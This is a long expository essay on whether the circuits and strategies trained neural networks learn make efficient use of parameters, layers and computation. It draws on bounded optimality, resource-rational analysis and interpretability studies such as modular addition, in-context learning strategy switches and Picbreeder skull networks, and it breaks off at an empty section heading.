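# Resource efficiency of the circuits and heuristics that trained networks learn

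## What it means for a trained network to use resources well

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters (or weights). Training sets these numbers through repeated small corrections on examples, so nobody designs the method the finished network uses to solve a task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this method from the parameters and the activity inside the network. Its findings raise the question of whether the methods networks learn make good use of limited resources, such as parameters, layers and training data, or are accidents of how training went.

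Two networks that do arithmetic show why efficiency is hard to judge. Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, completes "226 − 68 =" correctly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced such answers to many partial rules that act together, one of which favours any result between 150 and 180. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a far smaller network to add modulo 113, as if on a clock face with 113 hours, and found that it turns the numbers into angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. How elegant the trigonometry looks on paper, or how wasteful the rules look, doesn't settle which method is efficient. Sines and cosines are a roundabout way to add two whole numbers, and the many rules might take up only a small share of the larger model's eight billion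 parameters. Anyone who calls either network efficient has to say which resource it uses well and what it is being compared with.

### Networks, circuits and how researchers find them

Both networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each piece of its input (a number, a word, a sign) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the input to another, and a block of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and applies a simple non-linear function. The result, called its activation, determines how strongly the neuron adds a fixed pattern of output back into the vector. After the last layer, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits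 into probabilities. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range, and 158 gets the highest logit because other neurons raise it too.

A network's width refers to the number of neurons in a layer and the length of the vectors, and its depth is the number of layers. The network of Nanda and colleagues has one layer, vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons, for a total of a little over 225,000 parameters.

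Training begins from random parameters. The network answers the training examples, a formula (the loss) measures how far its probabilities are from the right answers, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Nanda and colleagues repeated this 40,000 times on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They also used weight decay, which in their setup shrinks every parameter by a tenth of a percent at each step. A weight that does nothing to reduce the loss therefore falls to half its size in about 700 steps, and a weight stays large only if gradient descent keeps restoring it. Weight decay penalizes a large weight norm, which is the overall size of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares).

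Interpretability researchers describe trained networks mostly in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as "both numbers are odd", that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a part of the network (neurons, attention heads and their connections) that carries out one identifiable computation. Researchers test a supposed circuit mainly by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network and seeing what changes. Nikankin and colleagues replaced every component outside their arithmetic circuit with its average activation over all arithmetic prompts, then measured the logit of the right answer. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is a model with every component averaged out and 1 is the intact model. This is good evidence that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, but not that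 it uses few resources, because ablation compares a network only with altered copies of itself, not with a different circuit for the same task.

### The best program and the best trade-off

The other kind of comparison needs a definition of performing well with limited resources. Computer science and psychology define this differently, and the difference matters here.

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, started from the classical ideal of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No machine meets this ideal on a hard problem, since it takes time to work out the best action. A chess computer that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore moved the question from actions to programs. Let *M* be a machine, *L* the set of all programs that *M* can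 run, and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) the expected utility that a program *l* earns when *M* runs it in the environments *E*. The bounded-optimal program is then

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all *l* in *L*,

which is to say the program that does best among all those the machine can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory (their example) can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score at tournament chess. The standard is attainable by construction, even if nobody can name the program that attains it.

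For a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the machine and a setting of the parameters to the program. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't favor networks that are thrifty or tidy. A bounded-optimal network may use every neuron it has, even if the last one improves performance only slightly. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating", so a circuit's beauty or ugliness doesn't settle whether it uses resources well.

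Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapted bounded optimality to human thinking and turned the limits into a cost. In the compact form that Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, give to the idea, the value of a strategy *h* is its expected utility minus its expected resource cost:

value(*h*) = E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*)]

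Here *u* is the utility of the result, *t* is how long the strategy runs, *ρ* is the resources it uses or blocks during that time, and E[…] averages over what may happen. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy that the agent can execute has a higher value. The formula subtracts an opportunity cost, because time and attention used for one decision are not available for the next. Lieder and Griffiths derive it from bounded optimality by dividing a life into episodes and subtracting from each episode's value what it takes from later ones. On this account, a resource has a cost only if the agent could have used it for something else, which is often not true of networks.

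Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people to be perfectly resource-rational, since the evolution and learning that adapt them have limits too. They also offer a weaker version, in which a strategy need only be the best given the information obtained so far about the environment. They present the framework as a way to build models of the mind. Its last step, when predictions fail, is to revise the assumed problem or the assumed penalties for using resources and try again. That is sensible in modelling, but it would be a poor way to show that a particular network is efficient, because someone free to choose the penalties afterwards can find one under which almost any behaviour comes out best.

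### What an efficiency claim has to name

In an invented example, strategy A has an accuracy of 0.98 and uses 10 units of some resource, while strategy B has an accuracy of 0.90 and uses 2. If one unit is worth *λ* in accuracy, the net value of A is 0.98 − 10*λ* and that of B is 0.90 − 2*λ*. A gains 0.08 in accuracy for 8 extra units, so it is better only if *λ* is less than 0.01. A third strategy, C, has an accuracy of 0.97 and uses 3 units.

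| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost | Net value at *λ* = 0.005 | Net value at *λ* = 0.01 | Net value at *λ* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.90 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.97 | 3 | 0.955 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A researcher who knew only A and B would wrongly call A efficient when resource use is penalized lightly and B efficient when it is penalized heavily. An efficiency claim therefore has to specify the resource, how heavily its use is penalized, the possible alternatives, and the standard that the strategy must meet.

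*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of resource, the number of bits needed to store an algorithm and the space, time or effort needed to run it. In a network, restricting the weights limits storage, while restricting the activations (by using fewer hidden neurons, say) limits the memory used to run the algorithm. Reducing one kind of resource use can increase the other. For example, looking up a sum in a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 is quick, but the table takes more storage than a short rule, which may need several steps to run.

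Which network counts as the most efficient depends on how much weight each resource is given. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained over a thousand image-recognition networks with separate penalties on breadth (channels per layer), depth (layers) and time (repeated processing steps). Among the networks that reached at least 70 percent accuracy, they found 32 that no other network matched or beat on all three resources at once. These 32 ranged from about 7 to 40 channels, from 2 to 6 layers and from 1.1 to 4.9 time steps. The penalties also interact: raising the time penalty from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.85 when breadth and depth were unpenalized, but from 0.54 to 0.38 when their penalties were highest. The networks were small to intermediate in scale, and whether large language models allow the same substitutions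 among breadth, depth and time is an open question.

A network's method should be compared with every method the network could have run, and with no others. A pocket calculator uses fewer resources to add than any transformer, but its method is an alternative for a transformer only if some setting of the transformer's parameters implements it.

The standard can be more or less strict. A global optimum is the best of all alternatives, but nobody can check that for a network with billions of parameters. A local optimum is a setting that no small change improves. The weakest claim is that a circuit does better than a named rival, and this is the claim that experiments can usually test. Russell and Subramanian propose another relaxed standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster or larger by some constant factor, it does at least as well in every sufficiently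 complex environment as any rival does on the original machine. A program that needs four times the memory of its best rival could pass, so this standard is lenient for judging whether a network uses resources efficiently.

### Three ways in which a cost can act

The training objective, the architecture, and the way training searches for solutions can each push a network to use fewer resources. Evidence that one of them does so is not evidence that the others do, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

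Weight decay is the standard example of a penalty in the objective, although the optimizer that Nanda and colleagues used shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The pressure towards small weights is similar. Butkus and colleagues used a loss that explicitly adds a weighted penalty for each resource to the task error. Such a penalty always applies, however much of the resource is left. Russell and Subramanian treat the analogous case of a fixed penalty *c* per unit of time. The best program is then the single decision procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*, where *q* is the procedure's quality and *t* is the time it takes.

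Width and depth act differently, as hard limits like a deadline. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program under a deadline is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In their example, three rules of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. With a 6-second deadline, the rule of quality 0.5 is best. With a 7-second deadline, the rule of quality 0.7 is best, and extending the deadline further changes nothing because all three rules already finish in time. By contrast, a penalty of more than 0.1 per second would give all three rules a negative net value, whatever the deadline.

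Training also limits how well a network uses its resources. Even when the architecture allows a better setting of the parameters, gradient descent may never reach it from its starting point with the data and steps available. Binz and colleagues note that sufficiently wide networks trained to approximate ideal statistical inference can express the ideal solution. They know of no theorem which guarantees that training finds it, although in practice the result is often close. Russell and Subramanian could prove more about their own, much simpler learner. It can fall short of the optimum because its rules may not be the best ones and because it may misjudge how good they are. If the rules fall short by at most *ε* and the estimates are off by at most *δ*, the total loss is, with high probability, at most *ε* + 2*δ*. The proof assumes a learning method that is guaranteed to find near-best rules,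 and gradient descent on a deep network has no such guarantee.

Efficiency and accident are also hardest to tell apart when the limit is on search. One can describe a clumsy circuit as the best that the available training could find, and Lieder and Griffiths's weaker definition leaves some room for this. But if every failure to find something better counts as a resource limit, then every trained network is optimal, and calling one optimal doesn't distinguish it from any other. An experimenter can make the claim testable by changing the supposed cause. If weight decay explains a circuit, then training with more or less of it should change the circuit in a predictable direction, and the same goes for width and the number of training steps. A property that varies with the random seed while all of these stay fixed is more likely to be an accident, at least if the variants differ in resource use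 or performance. If they don't, there may be several equally good solutions.

### Why an idle neuron saves nothing

The amount of computation per input, which is what most people think of when they hear the word "efficient", is almost irrelevant to this discussion. Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study are dense, which means that every input passes through every neuron in every layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a full table of weights, and the number of multiplications depends on the size of the table, not the values in it. In the modular-addition network, the block of 512 neurons takes 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 multiplications for each position in the input, whether the weights are random before training, encode a memorized list of answers, or implement the trigonometric method. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer,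 roughly 1.5 percent, are enough in the middle and late layers for a given arithmetic operation, but the model still computes the other 98.5 percent.

The formula *q* − *ct* gives the same result. Russell and Subramanian suggest, as an example, that a feedforward network's running time is proportional to its size. If so, *t* is the same for every setting of the parameters within one architecture, and the setting with the highest quality wins whatever the value of *c*. Speed and energy per input therefore cannot favour one circuit over another in a dense network of fixed size. The networks that Butkus and colleagues trained with a penalty on time do not run faster either, because the penalty measures how far the answer relies on later steps, not how much computation the network skips. Using fewer channels and layers saves computation only when somebody removes the unused ones, as the researchers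 did after training while keeping at least 98 percent of above-chance accuracy.

A single dense pass through a network uses a fixed amount of computation. However, networks that stop early on easy inputs, or send each input through only some of their parameters, can use less computation on one input than on another. A language model that writes out its intermediate steps runs another pass for every token it produces, so a long solution takes more computation than a short one.

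The remaining constraint is space, for which circuits compete. A neuron that serves one circuit may be unavailable to another, which is an opportunity cost in Lieder and Griffiths's sense if the network lacks space for some useful computation. The value of an extra neuron is the improvement it would bring. Where neurons are plentiful, that value is close to zero, just as an extra hour is worth little after the slowest rule has finished. The modular-addition network seems to have ample space. A complete table of its answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the network has more than 225,000 parameters, each many bits long, so a shortage of storage is unlikely to explain why it uses trigonometry. In a language model, the same neurons and dimensions have to serve grammar, facts, program code and arithmetic, so a neuron for results between 150 and 180 may well take the place of something else.

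## The case that networks learn resource-rational solutions

The claim that networks learn resource-rational solutions is testable. If a network's strategies are the best response to its training data under the limits on its learning, then someone who knows the data and the limits should be able to predict which strategy the network will use at each stage of training, without looking at its weights. Psychologists have long studied people this way, using a method that John Anderson introduced and called rational analysis. They specify a learner's goal, environment and constraints, derive the optimal behaviour, and compare it with what the learner does. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this for small transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, and their predictions were fairly close to what the transformers did.

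### Two ways to learn from a prompt

A model learns in context when it uses information in its input to improve its predictions while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a language model can read three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth. Wurgaft and colleagues studied in-context learning in transformers that they trained from scratch on artificial data, for which they could calculate what an ideal learner would predict.

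Each training set used a limited number of tasks, drawn at random from a much larger family. This number, the task diversity *D*, ranged from 4 to 4,096. In the balls-and-urns family, a task is an urn with fixed proportions of, say, eight types of ball. The network receives a series of draws and predicts the next one. In linear regression, a task is a hidden list of coefficients. The network receives some inputs with their outputs (the sum of the input's numbers weighted by the coefficients, plus noise) and predicts the output for a new input. In classification, a task is an item paired with a label, 0 or 1. The network receives noisy versions of several labelled items, then another noisy version of one of them, and predicts its label.

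Each family allows two ideal strategies. The memorizing predictor assumes the sequence comes from one of the *D* training tasks. It averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each task by its probability given the sequence so far. The generalizing predictor assumes the task could be any member of the larger family. With urns, it only has to count the balls of each type, add one to every count and turn the counts into proportions. In linear regression, it amounts to ridge regression, which fits coefficients while keeping them small. In classification, it copies the labels of the most similar items in the prompt, whereas the memorizing predictor ignores the prompt and looks the item up in a stored list.

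Suppose training used two urns, one with 80 percent red balls and one with 20 percent, and the prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The first urn is sixteen times as probable as the second, so the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of about 0.76. The generalizing predictor gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. The memorizing predictor works better for the two training urns. But if the balls come from a new urn that is half red, only the generalizing predictor's estimate will converge to the right probability as more balls are drawn.

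The researchers measured which strategy a network follows by placing its predictions on a scale from 0 (identical to the generalizing predictor) to 1 (identical to the memorizing one). Networks trained on few tasks ended up near 1, and networks trained on many ended up near 0. Networks trained on an intermediate number first came close to the generalizing predictor and later moved towards the memorizing one, which researchers call transient generalization. Minimizing the training loss does not by itself explain why these networks generalize first, because the memorizing predictor almost always has the lower loss on training sequences and the loss does not reward handling new tasks.

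### From Bayes' rule to a switch-over time

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the detour by treating training as Bayesian inference about which strategy to use. In their model, the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, and the weight *p* on the memorizing predictor is its probability after *N* training steps. The log-odds, *η* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are easier to work with. They are zero when both predictors are equally probable and positive when the memorizing one is more probable. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the sum of the evidence from the data and the log-odds before any data.

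In these settings, a predictor's loss on a sequence is, up to constants, the negative log probability it assigned to that sequence. After *n* sequences, the evidence for the memorizing predictor over the generalizing one is therefore *n* times *ΔL*, where *ΔL* is the generalizing predictor's average loss minus the memorizing predictor's.

Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a network does not learn everything it could from each sequence. The loss of many networks falls as a power law, *L*(*N*) ≈ *L*(∞) + *A*/*N*^*α*, where *L*(∞) is the loss after unlimited training, *A* is a constant and *α* sets how quickly the loss approaches *L*(∞). Summing *A*/*n*^*α* over *N* steps gives a total proportional to *N*^(1−*α*). The researchers treat this total as the effective amount of data and write it as *γN*^(1−*α*), where *γ* absorbs the constants. If *α* is 0.5, a hundred times as much training yields ten times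 as much effective data.

The odds before any data come from a simplicity bias. The researchers give each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*^*β*), where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The exponent *β* allows for the difference between what is long for an ordinary computer and what is hard for a transformer. Write *ΔK*^*β* for the complexity term, which one gets by raising each predictor's *K* to the power *β*, subtracting the generalizing value from the memorizing value, and multiplying by the natural logarithm of 2. Then

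*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) *ΔL* − *ΔK*^*β*.

Early in training *N* is small, the complexity term dominates, and the simpler predictor wins. The evidence keeps growing while the complexity term stays put, so the predictor with the lower loss wins in the end. The switch comes when *η* is zero, at

*N*\* = (*ΔK*^*β* / (*γ ΔL*))^(1/(1−*α*)).

With invented values of *α* = 0.5, *γ* = 1, a loss gap of 0.1 and a complexity term of 20, *N*\* is (20/0.1)², or 40,000 steps. The change is abrupt, as the weights for these values show:

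| Training steps | Evidence term | *η* | Weight on the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −10 | 0.00005 |
| 36,100 | 19 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 44,100 | 21 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 90,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Doubling the complexity term to 40 moves the switch to (40/0.1)², or 160,000 steps, four times as late. In the model, greater task diversity raises this term because a memorizing predictor needs a longer list for more urns, while the rule for counting balls stays the same length. More tasks also tend to shrink the loss gap, because a large enough sample of urns resembles the whole family. Halving the gap delays the switch by another factor of four. If the gap gets close to zero, the switch may require more training than is feasible.

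### How well the formula fits

For each combination of task family, prompt length, task dimension and network width, the researchers trained 11 transformers that differed in task diversity and mapped their behaviour over the course of training. They fitted *α*, *β* and *γ* on 80 percent of the points in each map and held back the rest as a check. An earlier method, which fits the mixing weight separately at every point, would need over 900 parameters for many of the same maps. Over 72 maps, the three-parameter model explained an average of 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' predictions in linear regression. Mean agreement in classification was 0.92, and the mean rank correlation in balls and urns was 0.97. Any mixture would do well if the two predictors mostly gave similar answers, so better evidence is that the model's weight *p* also matched the networks' position between the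 two predictors, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, although the researchers had not fitted it to that position.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested predictions from the formula. One contradicts an earlier claim that, in linear regression above a certain task diversity, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. They found that networks trained above that diversity approached both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. Another prediction is that the switch-over time grows faster than in proportion to task diversity. It did grow this way, though at the two highest diversities the networks switched later than predicted. Observing the switch took 2 million training steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512.

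Of these results, the effect of width looks most like an effect of scarce resources. Transformers with more neurons per layer memorized more, and the fitted *β* fell exponentially as width increased. This is what one would expect if the penalty on complexity came from the space it takes up, since a wider network has more room to store a long list of urns.

### Where the account is weak

The simplicity prior is an assumption, and its textbook form does not fit the data. Removing *β*, so that the prior was simply 2^(−*K*), made the model penalize complexity far more sharply than the transformers did. Removing *α* made it memorize much too early. An ideal Bayesian learner with the standard prior is therefore a poor model of a transformer, and two of the three free parameters compensate, *α* by making the model worse at learning and *β* by making it less strict about simplicity. The fit is still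 not trivial, because the same three values have to fit a whole map. But *β* is estimated from the behaviour it helps to explain, and the theory does not predict how much it should fall as the network gets wider.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the researchers estimated it by compressing files. They took the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored data it needs, ran four standard compression programs and used the smallest result. The size of a compressed Python file may have little to do with what is easy for a transformer, and this mismatch showed in three classification conditions. There, the networks memorized small sets of items although the two predictors had nearly equal losses and compressed sizes. The researchers restored the fit by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five in those conditions only. They report this as a limitation of their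 measure, but it is also an example of adjusting a complexity estimate after seeing the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The model also covers only part of the networks' behaviour. It applies only after an early phase, whose end the researchers set by a rule of thumb, and it describes predictions on training tasks, not on new ones. It includes only two competing strategies, while an earlier study by some of the same researchers found four in a related task with Markov chains (sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before). With a constant learning rate, many of the networks levelled off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor, whereas *p* rises to 1 in the formula. Lowering the learning rate during training could fix this, but in linear regression it worked with 500 warm-up steps (a period of gradually rising learning rate at the start) and failed with 5,000. The length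 of the warm-up is not part of the data or the task, so on a strict reading of optimality it shouldn't matter.

The analysis covers only the networks' outputs, which is its most serious gap for a question about circuits. A network whose predictions lie halfway between the two predictors might contain one circuit for each, or a single mechanism that corresponds to neither. Wurgaft and colleagues deliberately leave this open. They also mention work by Nguyen and Reddy, who derived the transition in a simplified classification task from the dynamics of gradient descent, with the two solutions learned at different speeds. If the generalizing solution comes first because it is quicker to learn, explanations based on speed and on simplicity could fit the same curves.

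According to Wurgaft and colleagues, two other groups reached a similar trade-off from different premises. Carroll and colleagues studied transient generalization in linear regression using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Their expression for the odds resembles the formula above but lacks the correction for slow learning. Their complexity measure depends on the architecture, as it arguably should, but they could not calculate it for the two predictors, so they made only qualitative comparisons. Elmoznino and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that training a network to predict the next item in a sequence favours solutions that are both accurate and simple. Agreement among the three approaches makes it more likely that some such trade-off is real, but it doesn't establish what the complexity term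 stands for.

### Is a simplicity prior a resource cost?

On paper, this closely resembles resource rationality. Dividing *η* by the effective amount of data gives the loss gap minus the complexity term per effective example, which has the same form as Lieder and Griffiths's benefit minus cost. In the invented example, 10,000 steps count as 100 effective examples, so the complexity term is 20/100 = 0.2 per effective example, which is larger than the loss gap of 0.1. After 90,000 steps it has dropped to about 0.07, which is smaller than the loss gap.

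However, this "cost" shrinks towards zero as training goes on, even though the network stays the same size and a stored list of urns takes up as much of it as before. An opportunity cost would therefore not shrink. The influence of a prior does, because enough data will outweigh what was probable before the data arrived.

The derivation itself suggests a different reading. In it, a predictor's prior probability is the total probability, before training, of all the parameter settings that implement it. Training finds a predictor more easily if many settings implement it, even if this saves no resources. A simplicity prior therefore doesn't by itself make a Bayesian learner resource-rational. The learner is resource-rational if the prior reflects a real limit on the network, such as a shortage of neurons, and the effect of width is so far the only evidence here that suggests it does.

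Wurgaft and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They count the biases of the architecture and the optimizer among the constraints, and they say that the useful question about in-context learning is "under what assumptions is it Bayesian". That stance is reasonable for prediction, but once these biases count as constraints, "optimal under constraints" excludes little of what we would otherwise call an accident of training.

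### Deep learning as a search for short programs

This work measures complexity by program length, which connects it to the more ambitious claim that deep learning succeeds because it finds short programs that explain the data. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in the 1960s. It considers every possible program, gives shorter ones a higher prior probability, and updates on the data. Its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable learner by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of that learner's program. No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, and even the known approximations take exponential time. Supporters of the claim argue that gradient descent is a feasible way to find the same kind of program, and they call this program synthesis. They use "program" to mean a composition of simple steps that each use only a few inputs, as opposed to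 one big table of answers.

Supporters' favourite example is the trigonometric method for modular addition. They also cite image classifiers, in which researchers have traced car detectors to detectors for wheels and windows, and those to edge and curve detectors that the network also uses for many other categories. Supporters also argue that a network would need an astronomical number of parameters to approximate an arbitrary function of a million pixels, whereas a reasonably small network can compute any function that a reasonably small logic circuit can. Since networks of practical size do recognize objects, the functions they learn must have some such structure. The size of a network alone cannot explain why it generalizes, because an image classifier can memorize a training set with randomly assigned labels, yet the same classifier generalizes when it is trained in the same way on the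 true labels. A bias towards short programs would account for both results, because random labels have no short description and true labels do.

These arguments show that the problems have structure and that networks can represent it. They give less support to the idea that training favours the shortest program, because a moderately compact solution would generalize too. Fully worked-out examples are also rare, and most come from small networks or special conditions. Supporters reply that a network may run a program in a form that present methods can't read. They cite researchers who applied the methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor and couldn't work out how it operates, although it was running programs. The point is fair, but anyone who relies on it has to say what a network without a program would look like.

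Supporters acknowledge two gaps in the theory. First, programs are discrete but a network's parameters vary continuously, so a network that runs one program can change gradually into one that runs another without crossing a clear boundary. Until someone defines which program a given setting of the parameters implements, that program's length is also undefined. Second, nobody has explained how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could search for short programs so much faster than any known method. Weight decay might help if small weights meant short programs, but that link needs its own argument.

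Even if the claim is right, a short program isn't necessarily resource-rational. Solomonoff's learner ignores running time and memory. A ten-layer transformer has to finish its computation within ten layers, so it can't use a short program that takes fifty sequential steps. A longer program that works in parallel may be the best it can do.

### Networks that pay for what they use

Ordinary training may not penalize resource use at all, and any penalty it does impose is hidden. Butkus and colleagues avoided this problem by adding explicit penalties on breadth, depth and time, whose strength they could set. Their image classifiers all began with 6 layers, 48 channels per layer and 5 processing steps, more than the task required. The breadth term ranks the channels in a layer by the size of their weights and shrinks the low-ranked ones most. The depth term shrinks later layers most. Its penalty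 grows with the fourth power of the layer's position, so it penalizes a weight in the sixth layer 16 times as heavily as one of the same size in the third.

As the penalties on breadth and depth increased, gradient descent concentrated the weights in fewer channels and layers. Under the same penalties, networks for recognizing handwritten digits mostly stayed smaller than networks for photographs. The penalties seem to have affected how the networks solved the task as well as their size, because shallow networks tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different ones from deep networks.

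A network that could distribute its time separately for each image was more accurate than networks with a fixed schedule that used the same average time. It also relied on later steps for partly covered images, which it had never seen in training. The time it spent on an image correlated with human reaction times at 0.30, and at 0.26 after the researchers controlled for image difficulty. The correlation is modest, but the network had not been trained on human data.

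This is good evidence that gradient descent can find economical solutions, at least in small networks, and it partly answers the worry that local search would miss them. It doesn't show that the solutions are the best possible, since they were compared only with other networks produced by the same procedure. More importantly, the networks economized on resources that training penalized. Standard training doesn't penalize the use of channels, layers or steps, so one can't assume that an ordinary network will be as economical unless some other pressure, such as weight decay or competition for space, takes the place of those penalties.

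### Strategy choice in reasoning models

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that networks can learn resource-rational solutions without an explicit penalty for computation. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so a longer solution takes more computation. Each problem has between 3 and 16 on/off variables, a set of trials that record the variables and an outcome, and a logical rule such as AND. The model has to find the two variables that determine the outcome. It can check one candidate pair at a time against the trials, which the researchers call permutation. Or it can go through the trials one at a time and strike out the pairs that don't fit, which they call elimination. Both take about the same number of checks in the worst case, but elimination requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs.

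The researchers gave 3,000 such problems to two pairs of models, DeepSeek R1 and V3 and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next. With very few variables the models mostly used permutation, and as the number of variables grew they shifted towards elimination. Each additional trial, however, lowered the odds of elimination by about 14 percent. The shift was weaker for XOR, a rule that gives a positive outcome when exactly one of the two variables is on, and for its opposite, XNOR. The Qwen models hardly used elimination on these two rules. Hu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between the benefit of a strategy and the computation it requires. Elimination is worth the computation when a single trial can remove many pairs, as it can with AND, but not when the list of candidates shrinks slowly. They say that no part of the training rewarded solutions that use less computation,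 and conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The number of candidate pairs, the number of trials and their interaction gave a pseudo-R² of 0.16 (a rough measure of how much better the predictors do than the average rate alone), so most of the variation in strategy remains unexplained. Another language model, Kimi-K2, classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test responses.

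The explanation for XOR also has a problem. If the variables are independent and each is on half the time, a trial rules out on average half of the wrong pairs under XOR and less than three-eighths of them under AND. Elimination should therefore shorten the list faster with XOR. AND makes the bookkeeping simpler, because a positive outcome rules out every variable that was off, and the solver can cross out single variables instead of keeping a list of pairs. The effort of keeping track would then be what matters, but the study does not measure it.

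Training for accuracy alone would produce much the same behaviour as training that also favoured using less computation. Models trained to give correct answers should learn to avoid a strategy on problems where it tends to fail, even if they had no reason to save computation. They may also have learned when to switch strategies from worked solutions written by people. Hu and colleagues also raise the possibility that longer reasoning reflects a limited ability to keep track of intermediate results, not a decision about how much effort to use. To separate these explanations, one could instruct the models to use each strategy on the same problems and compare accuracy and length. If the models, when left to choose, tended to use the shorter strategy where both were equally accurate, that would be evidence that they are sensitive to the amount of computation required.

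## The case that learned circuits are accidents of training

Most of the evidence for resource-rational networks concerns their outputs, which cannot settle how a network is organized inside. Many parameter settings compute the same function and so have the same loss. Gradient descent can learn a rule that covers only part of the task, because even a partial rule lowers the loss, and the rule stays as long as removing it would raise the loss. On this view, a trained network is an accumulation of such rules, and good performance is little evidence of how well its parts fit together. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that fragmentation is the default, because training usually finds a patchwork of rules first and there is little pressure to unify them once the predictions are good enough.

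*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People bred one, and gradient descent trained the other. The researchers call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle a single regularity, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

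### Two networks that draw the same skull

The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents and received a new generation of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish a result for others to continue breeding from, and the site set no target picture. A small network produced each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The networks started small, and an algorithm called NEAT mutated their weights and occasionally added neurons or connections.

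The inputs to such a network are the points of a square, so researchers can draw any neuron's activation over all possible inputs as a picture, an unusual advantage for interpretability.

In three attempts to train the evolved network's irregular wiring from random weights, gradient descent got stuck before it reproduced the skull image. Kumar and colleagues therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same function, adding neurons that only pass a value to the next layer. They gave a second network the same layers and activation functions but random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels. The resulting skull looks identical to the original. The conversion matters for claims about efficiency because it makes the evolved solution another possible setting of the parameters that gradient descent adjusted.

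In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and only 24 neurons compute a pattern not already present in an earlier layer. The trained network has far more distinct patterns, many of them fine ripples that look nothing like a skull, and symmetry appears only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also gradually changed one weight at a time, redrawing the picture at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, the same kind of change mostly warps the picture and breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose which of these sweeps to print, trying to show both networks at their best, and released the rest.

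The researchers tested whether the trained network has a hidden order that runs along directions mixing several neurons. They redrew its activations along their principal components (the directions in which they vary most), which made them look slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, and this still distorted the trained network's skull image, while the evolved network's skull stayed symmetric. Networks built only from ReLU neurons, a standard type that outputs zero for any negative input, looked disordered too. These checks make a hidden order less likely, but they cover only linear changes of coordinates, and the conclusion depends largely on how the pictures look.

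### What made the difference

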